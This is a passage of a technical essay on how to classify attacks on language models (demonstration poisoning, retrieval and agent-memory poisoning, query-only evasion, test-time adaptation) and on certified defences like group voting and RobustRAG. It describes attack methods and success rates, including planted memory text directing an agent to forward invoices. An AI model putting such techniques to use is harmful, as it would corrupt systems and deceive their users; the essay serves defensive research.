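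None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the requirements for these systems from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported. It left the two definitions and the text of Article 15 unchanged, but it lets some systems satisfy the article's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

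### How researchers and MITRE use the word

Researchers use the term "poisoning" less consistently than the law does. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strict view that poisoning happens during training, and contrasts it with adversarial examples, which alter inputs at inference. But its chapter on language models includes in-context learning and prompt injection among eight places where poisoning can happen.

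Under in-context learning, they describe ICLPoison and ICLAttack, the two attacks on demonstrations discussed earlier. They acknowledge that in-context learning happens at inference and leaves the weights unchanged, and suggest that traditional defences may struggle for this reason. By their own definition, these attacks are not poisoning. Their example of prompt injection fits even less well, because it involves no examples or stored data, only a user telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

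The survey also includes a borderline case, prefix tuning. This method freezes all of a pretrained model's weights and trains only a small set of extra numbers, which act like an invisible beginning to the prompt. An attacker who corrupts the data for this training can plant a backdoor in the prefix. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues describe experiments with two small language models in which corrupting 1–10% of the data was enough to cause lasting bad behaviour.

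This is poisoning on any sensible version of the strict view, even though the original weights never change. The test should therefore be whether an attack corrupts the fitting of any stored parameters, including a prefix's. Attacks on ordinary demonstrations still don't count as poisoning, because a prompt's author writes or selects the demonstrations as text and no training process adjusts them.

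MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, uses "poisoning" more widely still in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Several entries concern agents, here meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Four kinds of poisoning in the catalogue happen after training:

- *RAG Poisoning* means placing malicious content in the data that a retrieval system indexes, so that it turns up in later searches.
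- *AI Agent Context Poisoning* means manipulating what an agent's model reads, either through its saved memory or through earlier messages in the same conversation.
- *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* means leaving malicious content where an agent's tools will fetch it.
- *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* means tampering with the tools themselves, for example by changing their descriptions or adding hidden code.

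In each of these entries, someone corrupts something the system will rely on later. None of them treats prompts as training data, and in the last one the attacker might alter only ordinary software. "Poisoning" in this sense is compatible with "prompt injection", because "poisoning" describes tampering with the source and "prompt injection" describes what the text planted there does to the model. MITRE notes that content planted in a retrieval system may be false information or may itself contain a prompt injection. NIST's "knowledge base poisoning" also makes sense when read this way.

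The wider usage can mislead people about what has changed. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the entry for context poisoning, describes attacks on memory as a way to "persist changes to the LLM". These attacks change stored text that the model reads again in later sessions, but the model itself stays the same.

### Contexts that nobody clears

The best reply to the strict view also draws on MITRE's definitions. Two of the four entries mention persistent or long-term influence on an agent, which is a main reason to worry about poisoned weights. The argument that the effect ends when the context is cleared assumes that someone clears it. A false example in a retrieval pool can affect many users for as long as it stays there. If a service answers 100,000 queries a day and retrieves the example for one in a thousand, the example will appear in 100 prompts a day until someone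 removes it.

NIST classifies the 2016 attack on Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, as poisoning, and explains that Tay was updating in real time from its conversations. Suppose a newer chatbot has frozen weights but saves notes from its conversations and reads them before every reply to any user. If users fill the notes with abuse, the chatbot may behave much as Tay did. The strict view would call the attack on Tay poisoning and the attack on the newer chatbot a test-time attack, although the attackers did the same thing and the damage could last just as long.

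Changes to weights don't always last. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues describe a poisoning method whose effects gradually wear off if the developer later retrains the model on clean data. A label based on whether an attack changes the weights therefore doesn't reliably indicate how long the attack will last.

Context poisoning can also be short-lived. MITRE's entry includes attacks through earlier messages in a single conversation, and these normally end when the user starts a new one. The reply holds for shared retrieval pools and long-term memory, but it doesn't justify classifying every malicious prompt as poisoning.

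A defender of the strict view can answer that the malicious text persists in stored notes, not in the model. Deleting the newer chatbot's notes would restore its old behaviour at once, whereas Tay's weights would have stayed changed even if the conversations it had learned from were deleted. This difference is real, but deleting the notes is enough only if the bad text is still in one known place. An agent may have copied it into other notes or, as in NIST's example of the email worm, sent it to other people, and clearing one user's context would not remove those copies.

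## Whether the classification depends on the learning mechanism

The research on implicit gradient descent suggests a short argument that malicious demonstrations are poisoning:

1. In-context learning is a gradient update on the demonstrations.
2. Whatever drives an update is training data.
3. An attack through training data is causative.

The argument fails because "update" has to mean different things in the first two premises. Its conclusion could still be true, since attackers can poison systems that never run gradient descent and have no weights to fit.

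### Two meanings of "update"

If an update is defined narrowly as a step that reduces a model's error on a set of examples, it is reasonable to call those examples training data. But the evidence that in-context learning is such an update comes mainly from small transformers trained on regression. Deeper transformers trained on regression do something closer to a second-order method than to gradient descent, and in pretrained language models, most comparisons of in-context learning with fine-tuning are evidence against the claim.

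If implicit updates also count, the first premise is true of ordinary transformers, because the rank-one identity gives every prompt an implicit update. But the second premise then makes the whole prompt training data, even plain instructions.

The theorem that Dherin and colleagues proved also covers removing only part of a context, such as the first line of the spam prompt, "Label each message as spam or legitimate." Suppose that the perceptron's weights are (1, 2), and that the attention output is (3, 1) with the full prompt and (2, 1) without that line. The line's effect is the difference, (1, 0), and the formula gives a weight change of

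$$\Delta W=\frac{1\times(2,1)}{2^2+1^2}=(0.4,\ 0.2).$$

The new weights are (1.4, 2.2). Their dot product with (2, 1) is 5, the same value the original weights give with the full prompt. So the instruction has its own implicit update, although it contains no example or answer. If having an implicit update made the instruction training data, tampering with it would be a causative attack, and so would every other prompt injection.

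If the second premise were limited to implicit updates that come from labelled examples, what counts as training data would depend on the labels, and the update would add nothing to the argument.

The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of a causative attack, which doesn't require any particular kind of learner. The most extreme learner that Barreno and colleagues mention is a lookup table that stores the answer to every training example. The table has no weights to adjust, but an attacker can still change its answers by changing its entries.

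### Poisoning a classifier that fits no weights

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier is a more useful relative of the lookup table. It works like this:

1. Store a set of labelled examples.
2. When a new input arrives, find the $k$ stored examples closest to it.
3. Output the most common label among them.

A nearest-neighbor classifier fits nothing in advance and compares a query with its stored examples only after the query arrives, much as a language model does with demonstrations in a prompt. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) nevertheless call the stored examples training data, and call changing, adding or removing some of them in an attack poisoning.

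They also proved how much poisoning the classifier can withstand. If the winning label has $s_a$ votes and the runner-up has $s_b$, the answer stays the same as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b+t}{2}\right\rceil-1,$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the winning label and 0 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding up. If nine of a message's 11 nearest neighbours are spam, for example, the classifier can withstand three poisoned examples. Each can switch at most one vote, so three leave a majority of 6 to 5, and a fourth could reverse it.

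A defence with a proof like this is called a certified defence. Jia and colleagues tested a variant that counts the votes of all stored examples within a fixed distance of the input. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and assumed an attacker could poison 1,000 training examples. The variant's guaranteed accuracy was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than that of two defences that train many classifiers and combine their votes. In those defences, one poisoned example can corrupt several classifiers.

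Transformers can also learn to work this way. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proved that training can make a single softmax attention layer behave like a classifier that copies the label of the closest demonstration. Softmax helps by exaggerating differences between scores. In the earlier regression example, doubling the scores would raise the closer demonstration's share of the attention from about 0.95 to 0.998. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a follow-up, extends the result to several neighbours for transformers that work in steps. It also proves that a one-layer transformer can't get every such case right in a single pass.

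Here is what happens to three methods when an attacker changes the second answer in the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) to −4:

| Method | Answer to a query of 3, clean | Answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, learning rate 0.4 | 6 | −3.6 |
| Bayesian estimate from the earlier example | 5 | −3 |
| Copying the nearest demonstration's answer | 4 | −4 |

In each case, the attacker alters one answer before the query arrives, and the result has the wrong sign. Calling this poisoning for the first method and evasion for the third would be hard to justify, and also impractical, since nobody knows which method a large language model uses on a given prompt.

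### Four questions about an attack

A test that leaves out the mechanism can ask four questions instead:

- Who writes the malicious data? A user who writes bad demonstrations for their own query differs from an outsider who plants them in someone else's prompt.
- Is the data fixed before the query arrives? If it is, the attack usually has to work on inputs the attacker hasn't seen, as in the causative game.
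- How many queries and users does it affect?
- How long does it last?

Web security already distinguishes some attacks by duration. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In a reflected attack, the code comes back in the response to one request, while in a stored attack, the website saves the code and serves it to later visitors. Neither attack has to change the browser. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares ordinary indirect prompt injection to reflected attacks and attacks on an agent's memory to stored ones.

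*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also separates how malicious text enters a system from how long its influence lasts. The effects of both direct and indirect injections can end with the session or carry over into later ones. Under this distinction, as under MITRE's wider use of "poisoning", the same attack can be both a prompt injection and memory poisoning.

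The table below applies the four questions to seven settings. In the last two, the model changes its weights during use. In test-time training, it takes a few gradient steps, usually on the query or related examples, answers the query, and then restores its original weights. In continual test-time adaptation, it keeps the changes and continues updating as more queries arrive.

| Setting | Who writes the malicious data | Fixed before the query? | Who and what it affects | How long it lasts | Weights change? |
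|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared few-shot template | The developer, or someone who tampers with the template | Yes | All users' queries | Until someone corrects the template | No |
| Retrieval pool | Anyone who can add to the pool | Yes, but the query determines which entries the model reads | Any user whose query retrieves the entry | Until someone removes the entry | No |
| Agent memory | The agent, often from text an outsider planted | Yes, for later tasks | Later tasks, for one user or several | Until someone deletes the entry and any copies | No |
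| A user's own demonstrations | The user | Often, but the same person writes both | That user's queries | One conversation | No |
| Query-only attack | The sender of the query | No | One query | One answer | No |
| Test-time training with a reset | Usually the user | Not necessarily | One query | One answer | Yes, temporarily |
| Continual test-time adaptation | Any user | Yes, for later queries | Other users' later queries | Until a reset or further updates undo it | Yes |

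The shared template comes closest to an ordinary training set, because the same examples accompany every query. A retrieval pool is more like a nearest-neighbour classifier, since the service typically searches for the stored entries closest to the query. A few bad entries in the pool may be enough to cause harm. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentPoison, an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned. However, the attack plants backdoors, so it affects only queries that trigger them.

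*Thought-Transfer* distinguishes attacks through demonstrations from training-time poisoning partly because the attacker has to intervene while the model is running, for instance by intercepting a user's input. This is less true when the demonstrations come from a retrieval pool, because the attacker can plant an entry beforehand and the service will later put it into prompts.

### An attack confined to the query

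At the other extreme are attacks that leave the demonstrations alone. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, attacked classifiers that used Llama 3.1 8B with 32 demonstrations. The attacker could change only the text to be classified, knew nothing about the model's internals and could not send it any test messages while preparing the attack. They tried three methods:

- adding a false claim about the text, such as "This is a positive text!"
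- imitating the prompt's layout, to blur the boundary between the demonstrations and the query
- burying the harmful content in a large amount of harmless text.

In the sentiment task, a single false claim at the end reduced the share of negative texts the classifier recognised from 95.3% to zero. Four claims reduced its detection of illicit advertising by 78.9 percentage points. Older attacks based on misspellings and synonyms had almost no effect under the same restrictions.

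He and colleagues say that their results on DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, were generally consistent with these, but this holds only for illicit advertising. On DeepSeek, the false claims lowered detection by 60.2 points for illicit advertising, 19.6 points for negative sentiment and 8 points for toxic text. On Llama, they lowered detection of toxic text by 69.2 points.

These are evasion attacks, even the one that imitates the prompt's layout. If a spammer's message contains text that looks like another labelled example, the model may treat it like the real demonstrations. But the fake example affects only how the model labels the spammer's own message, whatever the model does with it internally.

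### When the weights change during use

Test-time training performs an actual gradient update on the model's weights. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a model that adapts to examples that may come from the user, answers, and then returns to its original weights. A user who supplies bad examples can therefore change the weights without affecting anyone else, so the consequences are much the same as if the user had put bad demonstrations in their own prompt.

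Continual adaptation is different because other people's queries go through the altered model. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, studied image classifiers that update themselves on unlabelled images as they arrive. The attacker submits images with small, carefully chosen distortions to make the classifier fail on other users' images. In an ordinary evasion attack, the attacker wants the distorted images themselves to be misclassified.

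Earlier studies often gave attackers unrealistic advantages, such as access to the current weights or to other users' images. Su and colleagues gave attackers only the original weights and the model's responses to the attackers' own images. The attackers used these to train a copy of the changing model, and used the copy to design their images.

The results depended heavily on the adaptation method. On CIFAR10-C, a set of small photographs degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions, the strongest attack on a method called TENT had these effects on other users' error rates:

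| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.81% | not applicable |
| TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.54% |

TENT adjusts some of the weights to make the model's predictions more confident, without filtering out suspicious images. Under attack, it did far worse than an unadapted model. CoTTA uses a moving average of past weights, so a few bad images have little influence, and none of the seven attacks in this set-up raised its error rate above 18.4%. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested, which is true of some methods but hardly of TENT.

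Something similar can happen to language models. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which a model answers each incoming question 64 times, treats the most common answer as correct, and updates its weights to give that answer more often. On competition maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 22.0% to 31.5%. When the researchers mixed in jailbreak prompts, the model's accuracy ended at 18.1%, lower than before it adapted. These prompts contained no maths and no labelled answers. Other models lost less. The same prompts reduced one Qwen model's final accuracy only from 37.7% to 35.0%.

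Attacks on test-time adaptation models are causative in the original sense, since they change a learner that is still training. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) calls them "poisoning", although they take place entirely while the model is in use. So even on the strict view, a test-time attack can count as poisoning, provided that it changes the weights.

### Poisoned agent memory

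An agent with memory can behave similarly without any change to its weights. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) tested how long one piece of planted text keeps affecting an agent. In the main experiment, the agent worked through a series of tasks in one area, such as banking or travel. It began each task with a fresh context, plus whatever the memory system retrieved. The attacker added text to one tool result during the first task and did nothing after that. Such text might claim that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address.

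The researchers compared five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. They also had another model revise the planted text repeatedly, based on how well it worked in trial runs. The results with the revised text were:

| Memory system | First task affected | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
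| A-MEM | 19.4% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

In all five systems, the text affected a larger share of later tasks than of the tasks in which the agent first read it. An attack that does more harm later than at first looks much more like poisoning than evasion. But the text had been revised to work on later tasks, and the original was more effective in the first task.

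The memory system matters as much as the model. Graphiti nearly always stored the text in some form, but its searches return extracted facts about how things are related. In one case the researchers inspected, these facts omitted the attacker's text. In A-MEM, about 63% of later retrievals included entries that the agent had created or rewritten after the first task, so deleting the original entry would often not be enough.

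Memories that already hold a lot of other material are harder to poison. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into memory and used tasks from several areas, the text affected only 4.7% of later tasks with A-MEM and none with Letta. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also warns that an earlier attack's reported success rate of over 70% came largely from idealised settings.

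Xie and colleagues studied injections that carry over between sessions and found that success also depends on the kind of content. They ended the session in which the attacker's text arrived, kept only the agent's stored files and memory, and then gave the agent an innocent request. The attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on average across five models. False facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases, while attempts to change the agent's preferences succeeded in only 6.8%.

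### The strict view's answer

A defender of the strict view can accept all these results and still reserve "poisoning" for attacks on training. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) define poisoning as any attack on the training or fine-tuning phase. They call the term "underspecified" because some researchers use it only for corrupted data, while others also use it for tampering with the training procedure. Extending it to memory and retrieval would make it even vaguer.

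The nearest-neighbour classifier is a harder case for this view. The obvious reply is that its stored examples are the model, so changing them changes the model. The classifier can't classify anything without them, whereas a language model can often do a task without demonstrations. In tests by He and colleagues, for instance, DeepSeek V3.1 performed best with no demonstrations.

This is a real difference, but it depends on the task. A model can't sort support tickets by a company's invented codes unless something in the prompt explains the codes or shows how to use them. If saving examples counts as training for a nearest-neighbour classifier, anyone who holds the strict view needs to explain why saving them in a retrieval pool doesn't. Deleting a bad entry repairs either system at once, so that can't be the reason.

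A better objection from the strict view is that the four questions also admit too much. Suppose an attacker plants the wrong opening hours for a shop in a retrieval pool. The entry is there before the query, reaches many users and lasts until someone removes it. But a model that repeats the hours has only looked up a false fact and hasn't learned a rule that it applies to new cases. The four questions measure how far an attack reaches, and a wide reach alone does not show that the model learned anything.

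A compromise would be to call an attack poisoning only if it corrupts stored material from which the system generalises. Mislabelled examples in a shared template or retrieval pool would qualify, but the false opening hours would not. A planted preference for forwarding invoices is a borderline case, because the agent applies it to new invoices but could be following an instruction rather than generalising.

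Under both the strict view and the four questions, the query-only attack and a user's own bad demonstrations are test-time attacks, and attacks on continual adaptation are poisoning. The two differ on shared templates, retrieval pools and agent memory, where the effects can be wide and lasting even though the weights stay the same. Test-time training with a reset is the opposite case, because the weights change but the attack affects only one answer.

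Even a query-only attack can become a disputed case if a service puts several users' messages into one prompt to save money. A false claim or fake example in one message could then affect how the model labels the others. The sender would have written only their own query, but that query would be part of the context for everyone else in the batch.

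## What the classification changes for defenders

Whether people call a malicious example poisoning or evasion affects which defences they try first. Against poisoning, defenders check where each example came from, remove examples that do damage, and combine the rest so that no single one has much influence. They also assume a limit on how many examples the attacker can corrupt, and work out what the system can guarantee within that limit. Against evasion, they filter or rewrite suspicious inputs, or train the model on attacked inputs, as Anwar and colleagues did with regression transformers.

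Most companies that build on a language model can't retrain it, so they can't use adversarial training. But they usually choose the demonstrations, so they can use defences developed against training-data poisoning. Many of these defences require retraining the model, which takes a lot of compute, but the equivalent for a prompt is one call to the model with different demonstrations.

### Testing examples one at a time

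Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence for SpamBayes called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It tests each new email before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails with known labels from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more validation emails the second filter gets wrong.
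4. Repeat this with five random draws, and reject the new email if it does substantial harm on average.

Every dictionary-attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails and no others. However, the procedure needs ten training runs per email. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) calls it computationally expensive and warns that it can overfit when the dataset is small.

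To test a demonstration in a prompt, the defender only has to delete it and call the model again. Testing 30 demonstrations on 50 labelled messages takes 1,550 calls: 50 with the full prompt and 50 with each of the 30 shortened prompts. A service with a shared template would need to do this only when the template changes. A service that retrieves demonstrations from a pool can't test every combination of entries, but it can test each new entry by adding it to a standard prompt.

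Removing one example at a time can miss examples that work together. In the earlier Bayesian spam example, a prompt with two correct and seven false demonstrations gives the right label only 10.1% of the time. Removing one false demonstration raises this to 11.2%, because the other six still outweigh the correct ones. Attackers can also keep each example's effect small on purpose. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that RONI missed most attack examples with a low individual impact.

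### Tracing an answer to a demonstration

*DETAIL* (2024) offers a faster way to find the demonstrations that influenced an answer. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test case would change if one training example counted slightly more. These normally require a model whose weights depend on the examples. DETAIL instead fits a ridge regression to the language model's internal activations and calculates each demonstration's influence on that regression.

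To find false labels, it calculates each demonstration's influence on itself. *TICDA* (2026), which applies a similar method to data in tables, writes this self-influence as

$$T_i=h_i\,r_i^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the regression's error on demonstration $i$, and $h_i$, its leverage, measures how strongly the demonstration pulls the fit towards itself. With one input and no penalty on large weights, the leverage is $x_i^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared inputs. Suppose four demonstrations have the inputs 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the last has a false answer. The best-fitting weight is 1 instead of the correct 2:

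| Demonstration | Error | Leverage | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| (1, −8) | −9 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

The false demonstration stands out even though it has distorted the fit.

DETAIL tested this on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 13B, using prompts with 20 demonstrations, four of them mislabelled. The usual labels were replaced with meaningless letters so that the models had to learn from the examples. Checking the demonstrations in order of self-influence found the false labels much sooner than checking them in random order. Leave-one-out testing did little better than random order and took about ten times as long as self-influence. But each prompt had only one query, so this is weak evidence about RONI, which averages over a validation set.

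In another test, they removed 10 of the 20 demonstrations. Accuracy on film reviews (SST-2) was 60.7% when they removed the 10 with the lowest influence scores and 46.9% when they removed 10 at random. Scores calculated on Vicuna also worked for GPT-3.5, whose internals the researchers could not see. Removing demonstrations by these scores instead of at random raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 17.9 percentage points over four datasets.

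Defenders can use influence scores without a theory connecting them to in-context learning. DETAIL is based on the view that transformers run an optimiser on their demonstrations, but its success does little to confirm that view, because a regression on a model's internal numbers can flag labels that disagree with those of similar examples, whatever the model itself does with them. *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis* (2024), which also uses influence scores, acknowledges that such a theory is still missing, because no gradient updates take place.

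The mislabelled examples in these tests were random mistakes, which are easier to find than a planned attack. In ICLAttack and ICLPoison, every label is correct, so looking for wrong labels is unlikely to help. If an attacker controls most of the prompt, the clean examples become the outliers.

### Certified voting

Since detection can fail, defenders can also limit how much damage an undetected example does. Suppose the mail service divides 30 demonstrations into ten fixed groups of three. It sends the query to the model ten times, once with each group, and outputs the most common answer. Eight groups answer "legitimate" and two answer "spam". Each demonstration belongs to one group, so corrupting it can change at most one vote:

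| Corrupted demonstrations | Worst possible vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 2 | Legitimate |
| 1 | 7 to 3 | Legitimate |
| 2 | 6 to 4 | Legitimate |
| 3 | 5 to 5 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | Spam |

Two corrupted demonstrations cannot change the answer, but three can force a tie. The reasoning is the same as for the nearest-neighbour classifier, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses the general rule that an answer is safe from $k$ changes if it leads by at least $2k+1$ votes. The service could also decline to answer when there is no strict majority, as the ensemble in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) does. An attacker could then block the answer with three corrupted demonstrations but would need a fourth to reverse it.

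The guarantee holds however the model learns, whether by running gradient descent, recognising a task or copying the nearest example, provided that it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The groups also have to stay fixed, because adding one example could change several votes if it moved other examples into different groups.

Voting requires far fewer resources here than in training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the training version, Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains a separate classifier on each part of the data. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), such defences may require training and storing thousands of models, and potentially thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs. The mail service needs ten calls and no training. Splitting the demonstrations across the calls adds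 no demonstration text, but the service has to repeat the instruction and the query in each call.

The less obvious drawback is that each vote relies on only three demonstrations. This may not matter much for a familiar task like spam filtering, but a model that has to learn a company's invented ticket codes may need more than three.

Voting can work even where the guarantee does not apply. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* reports an attack that corrupted 10% of the data recording which answers people prefer. For one target, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against 20 models that voted on each word. With that much corruption, almost every part of the data probably contained some bad examples, so a worst-case guarantee would have been useless.

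How many corrupted demonstrations end up in a prompt depends on how the service selects them. If it draws 30 at random from a large pool in which 1% of the entries are corrupted, about 0.3% of prompts will contain three or more, compared with 59% if 10% of the entries are corrupted. But if the service retrieves the entries most similar to the query, an attacker can fill a prompt while controlling a tiny part of the pool, by writing many entries that resemble an expected query. Tracking provenance helps because the service can then limit how many demonstrations come from one source, which makes it harder to exceed the budget unless the attacker can easily pose as many sources.

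Voting on demonstrations also does not protect against malicious queries. All ten calls contain the same query, so a false claim like those in ICL-Evader could change every vote.

### Comparing distances instead of prompting

For classification, a service can avoid putting the examples in a prompt. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) uses a pretrained model only to turn each example and query into an embedding. For each label, it measures the distance from the query to every example with that label, discards an equal number of the smallest and largest distances, and averages the rest. It then assigns the query the label with the smallest average.

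Suppose there are five examples per label and the method discards two distances at each end, which leaves only the middle one. The distances to the spam examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those to the legitimate examples are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The middle values are 3 and 8, so the answer is spam. An attacker who corrupts two examples of each label can raise the spam value no higher than 5 and bring the legitimate value no lower than 6, so the answer is still spam. An attacker who corrupts three of the five examples for a label could control its middle value completely.

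Wang and colleagues proved that with one more corrupted example than their limit allows, some attack can change the answer or force a tie. In tests on images, FCert was about as accurate as standard methods when there was no attack, and it guaranteed higher accuracy than earlier certified defences. The same was true when it sorted newsgroup posts by topic using embeddings from Google and OpenAI. The basic set-up had only 100 test inputs, so small differences between methods mean little.

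FCert adds almost no computing time. On bird photographs, preparing the classifier and labelling one query took about 8 milliseconds, compared with 9 for a standard undefended method and 297 for a vote among 1,000 classifiers. However, FCert can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't follow written instructions or compose an answer. It also relies on the pretrained model being trustworthy, and it doesn't cover backdoor attacks that alter the query as well as the examples.

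### Certified answers from retrieved documents

A system that writes answers from retrieved documents can't simply count labels, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a defence called RobustRAG that gets around this. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model respond to each group separately, and combines the responses in one of two ways:

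- It counts keywords, at most once per response, and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent ones without seeing the passages again.
- It combines the groups' probabilities for each next word as it writes the answer. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so a corrupted group can shift the total only by a limited amount.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. With one malicious passage among ten, it guaranteed correct answers to 38% of the questions, while ordinary retrieval guaranteed none. The proof doesn't settle whether an attack would succeed on the other 33% that RobustRAG normally got right.

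Xiang and colleagues also tested RobustRAG against planted falsehoods and injected instructions, and it reduced the success rates of these attacks from over 90% to about 10%. So a defence modelled on robust training can also work against prompt injection, as long as the attacker controls only a few passages. If the malicious passages outnumber the useful honest ones, even a person could not work out the right answer from what was retrieved.

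*PRA-RAG* (2026) samples groups of three from eight retrieved texts, so the groups can overlap. One bad text appears in 37.5% of the possible groups, while one bad demonstration in the mail example affects one group in ten. The method for combining the results therefore has to tolerate corruption in a larger share of the groups.

### Adding clean examples

A defender can add good examples to a prompt instead of splitting it up. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *ICLShield* to defend against backdoors planted in demonstrations. Their theory is Bayesian and doesn't involve gradient descent. They assume the model infers two tasks from a poisoned prompt, the real one and the attacker's, and that the odds between them limit how often the attack can succeed.

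In the earlier example, three meeting notes mislabelled as spam made the odds 7.4 to 1 in favour of the false task, in which messages about meetings are spam. Adding correct demonstrations about watches would not change these odds. But adding one correctly labelled meeting note would make them 1.2 to 1 in favour of the ordinary task, and adding a second would make them 11 to 1.

A defender usually doesn't know which messages the attacker has targeted. ICLShield therefore chooses half of its clean examples for their similarity to the poisoned demonstrations. The other half are examples whose correct labels the model already predicts with high confidence. Ren and colleagues found that six added examples were a good compromise between protection and length. Some of their results against ICLAttack were:

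| Model and task | Attack success, undefended | With ICLShield | Accuracy on clean queries, undefended | With ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, film reviews | 99.5% | 38.4% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, news topics | 20.4% | 9.3% | 69.1% | 51.9% |
| OPT-66B, film reviews | 100% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o, news topics | 11.8% | 2.3% | 89.5% | 88.9% |

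The defence reduced accuracy slightly for some models and a lot for others. For GPT-NeoX on news topics, it reduced attack success by 11 percentage points but accuracy by 17, so it was hardly worth using there.

In its main tests, ICLShield reduced attack success by an average of 29.1 points, while two filters for suspicious text reduced it by 3.5 and 3.1 points. One filter deletes words that look out of place, and the other translates the text into another language and back to destroy hidden triggers. The triggers were often ordinary phrases, which survive both filters. In this case, treating the demonstrations as a dataset to repair worked better than treating them as suspicious input.

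ICLShield needs clean examples, and a service with enough of them could use them instead of the untrusted demonstrations. The defence makes more sense when someone else controls part of the prompt, as with a shared template. Ren and colleagues tested ICLShield only against existing attacks, so an attacker who knows about the defence might do better.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, a standard protection for training data, also works for demonstrations. It ensures that changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. This makes membership inference harder because the system responds almost the same way with or without that record.

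Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, start from the same design as certified voting. They divide the demonstrations into separate groups, collect the model's response to each group, and add random noise when combining the responses. If the vote is 8 to 2, changing one demonstration makes it 7 to 3 at worst, and the noise hides the difference. They test this on four classification and two text-generation tasks and report a good balance between privacy and usefulness.

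The same limit offers some protection against poisoning. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the system gives a wrong answer 5% of the time. One corrupted demonstration can multiply this rate by at most 1.65, to 8.2%, and three can raise it to at most 22%. The limit bounds the increase in risk but, unlike certified voting, never guarantees a correct answer.

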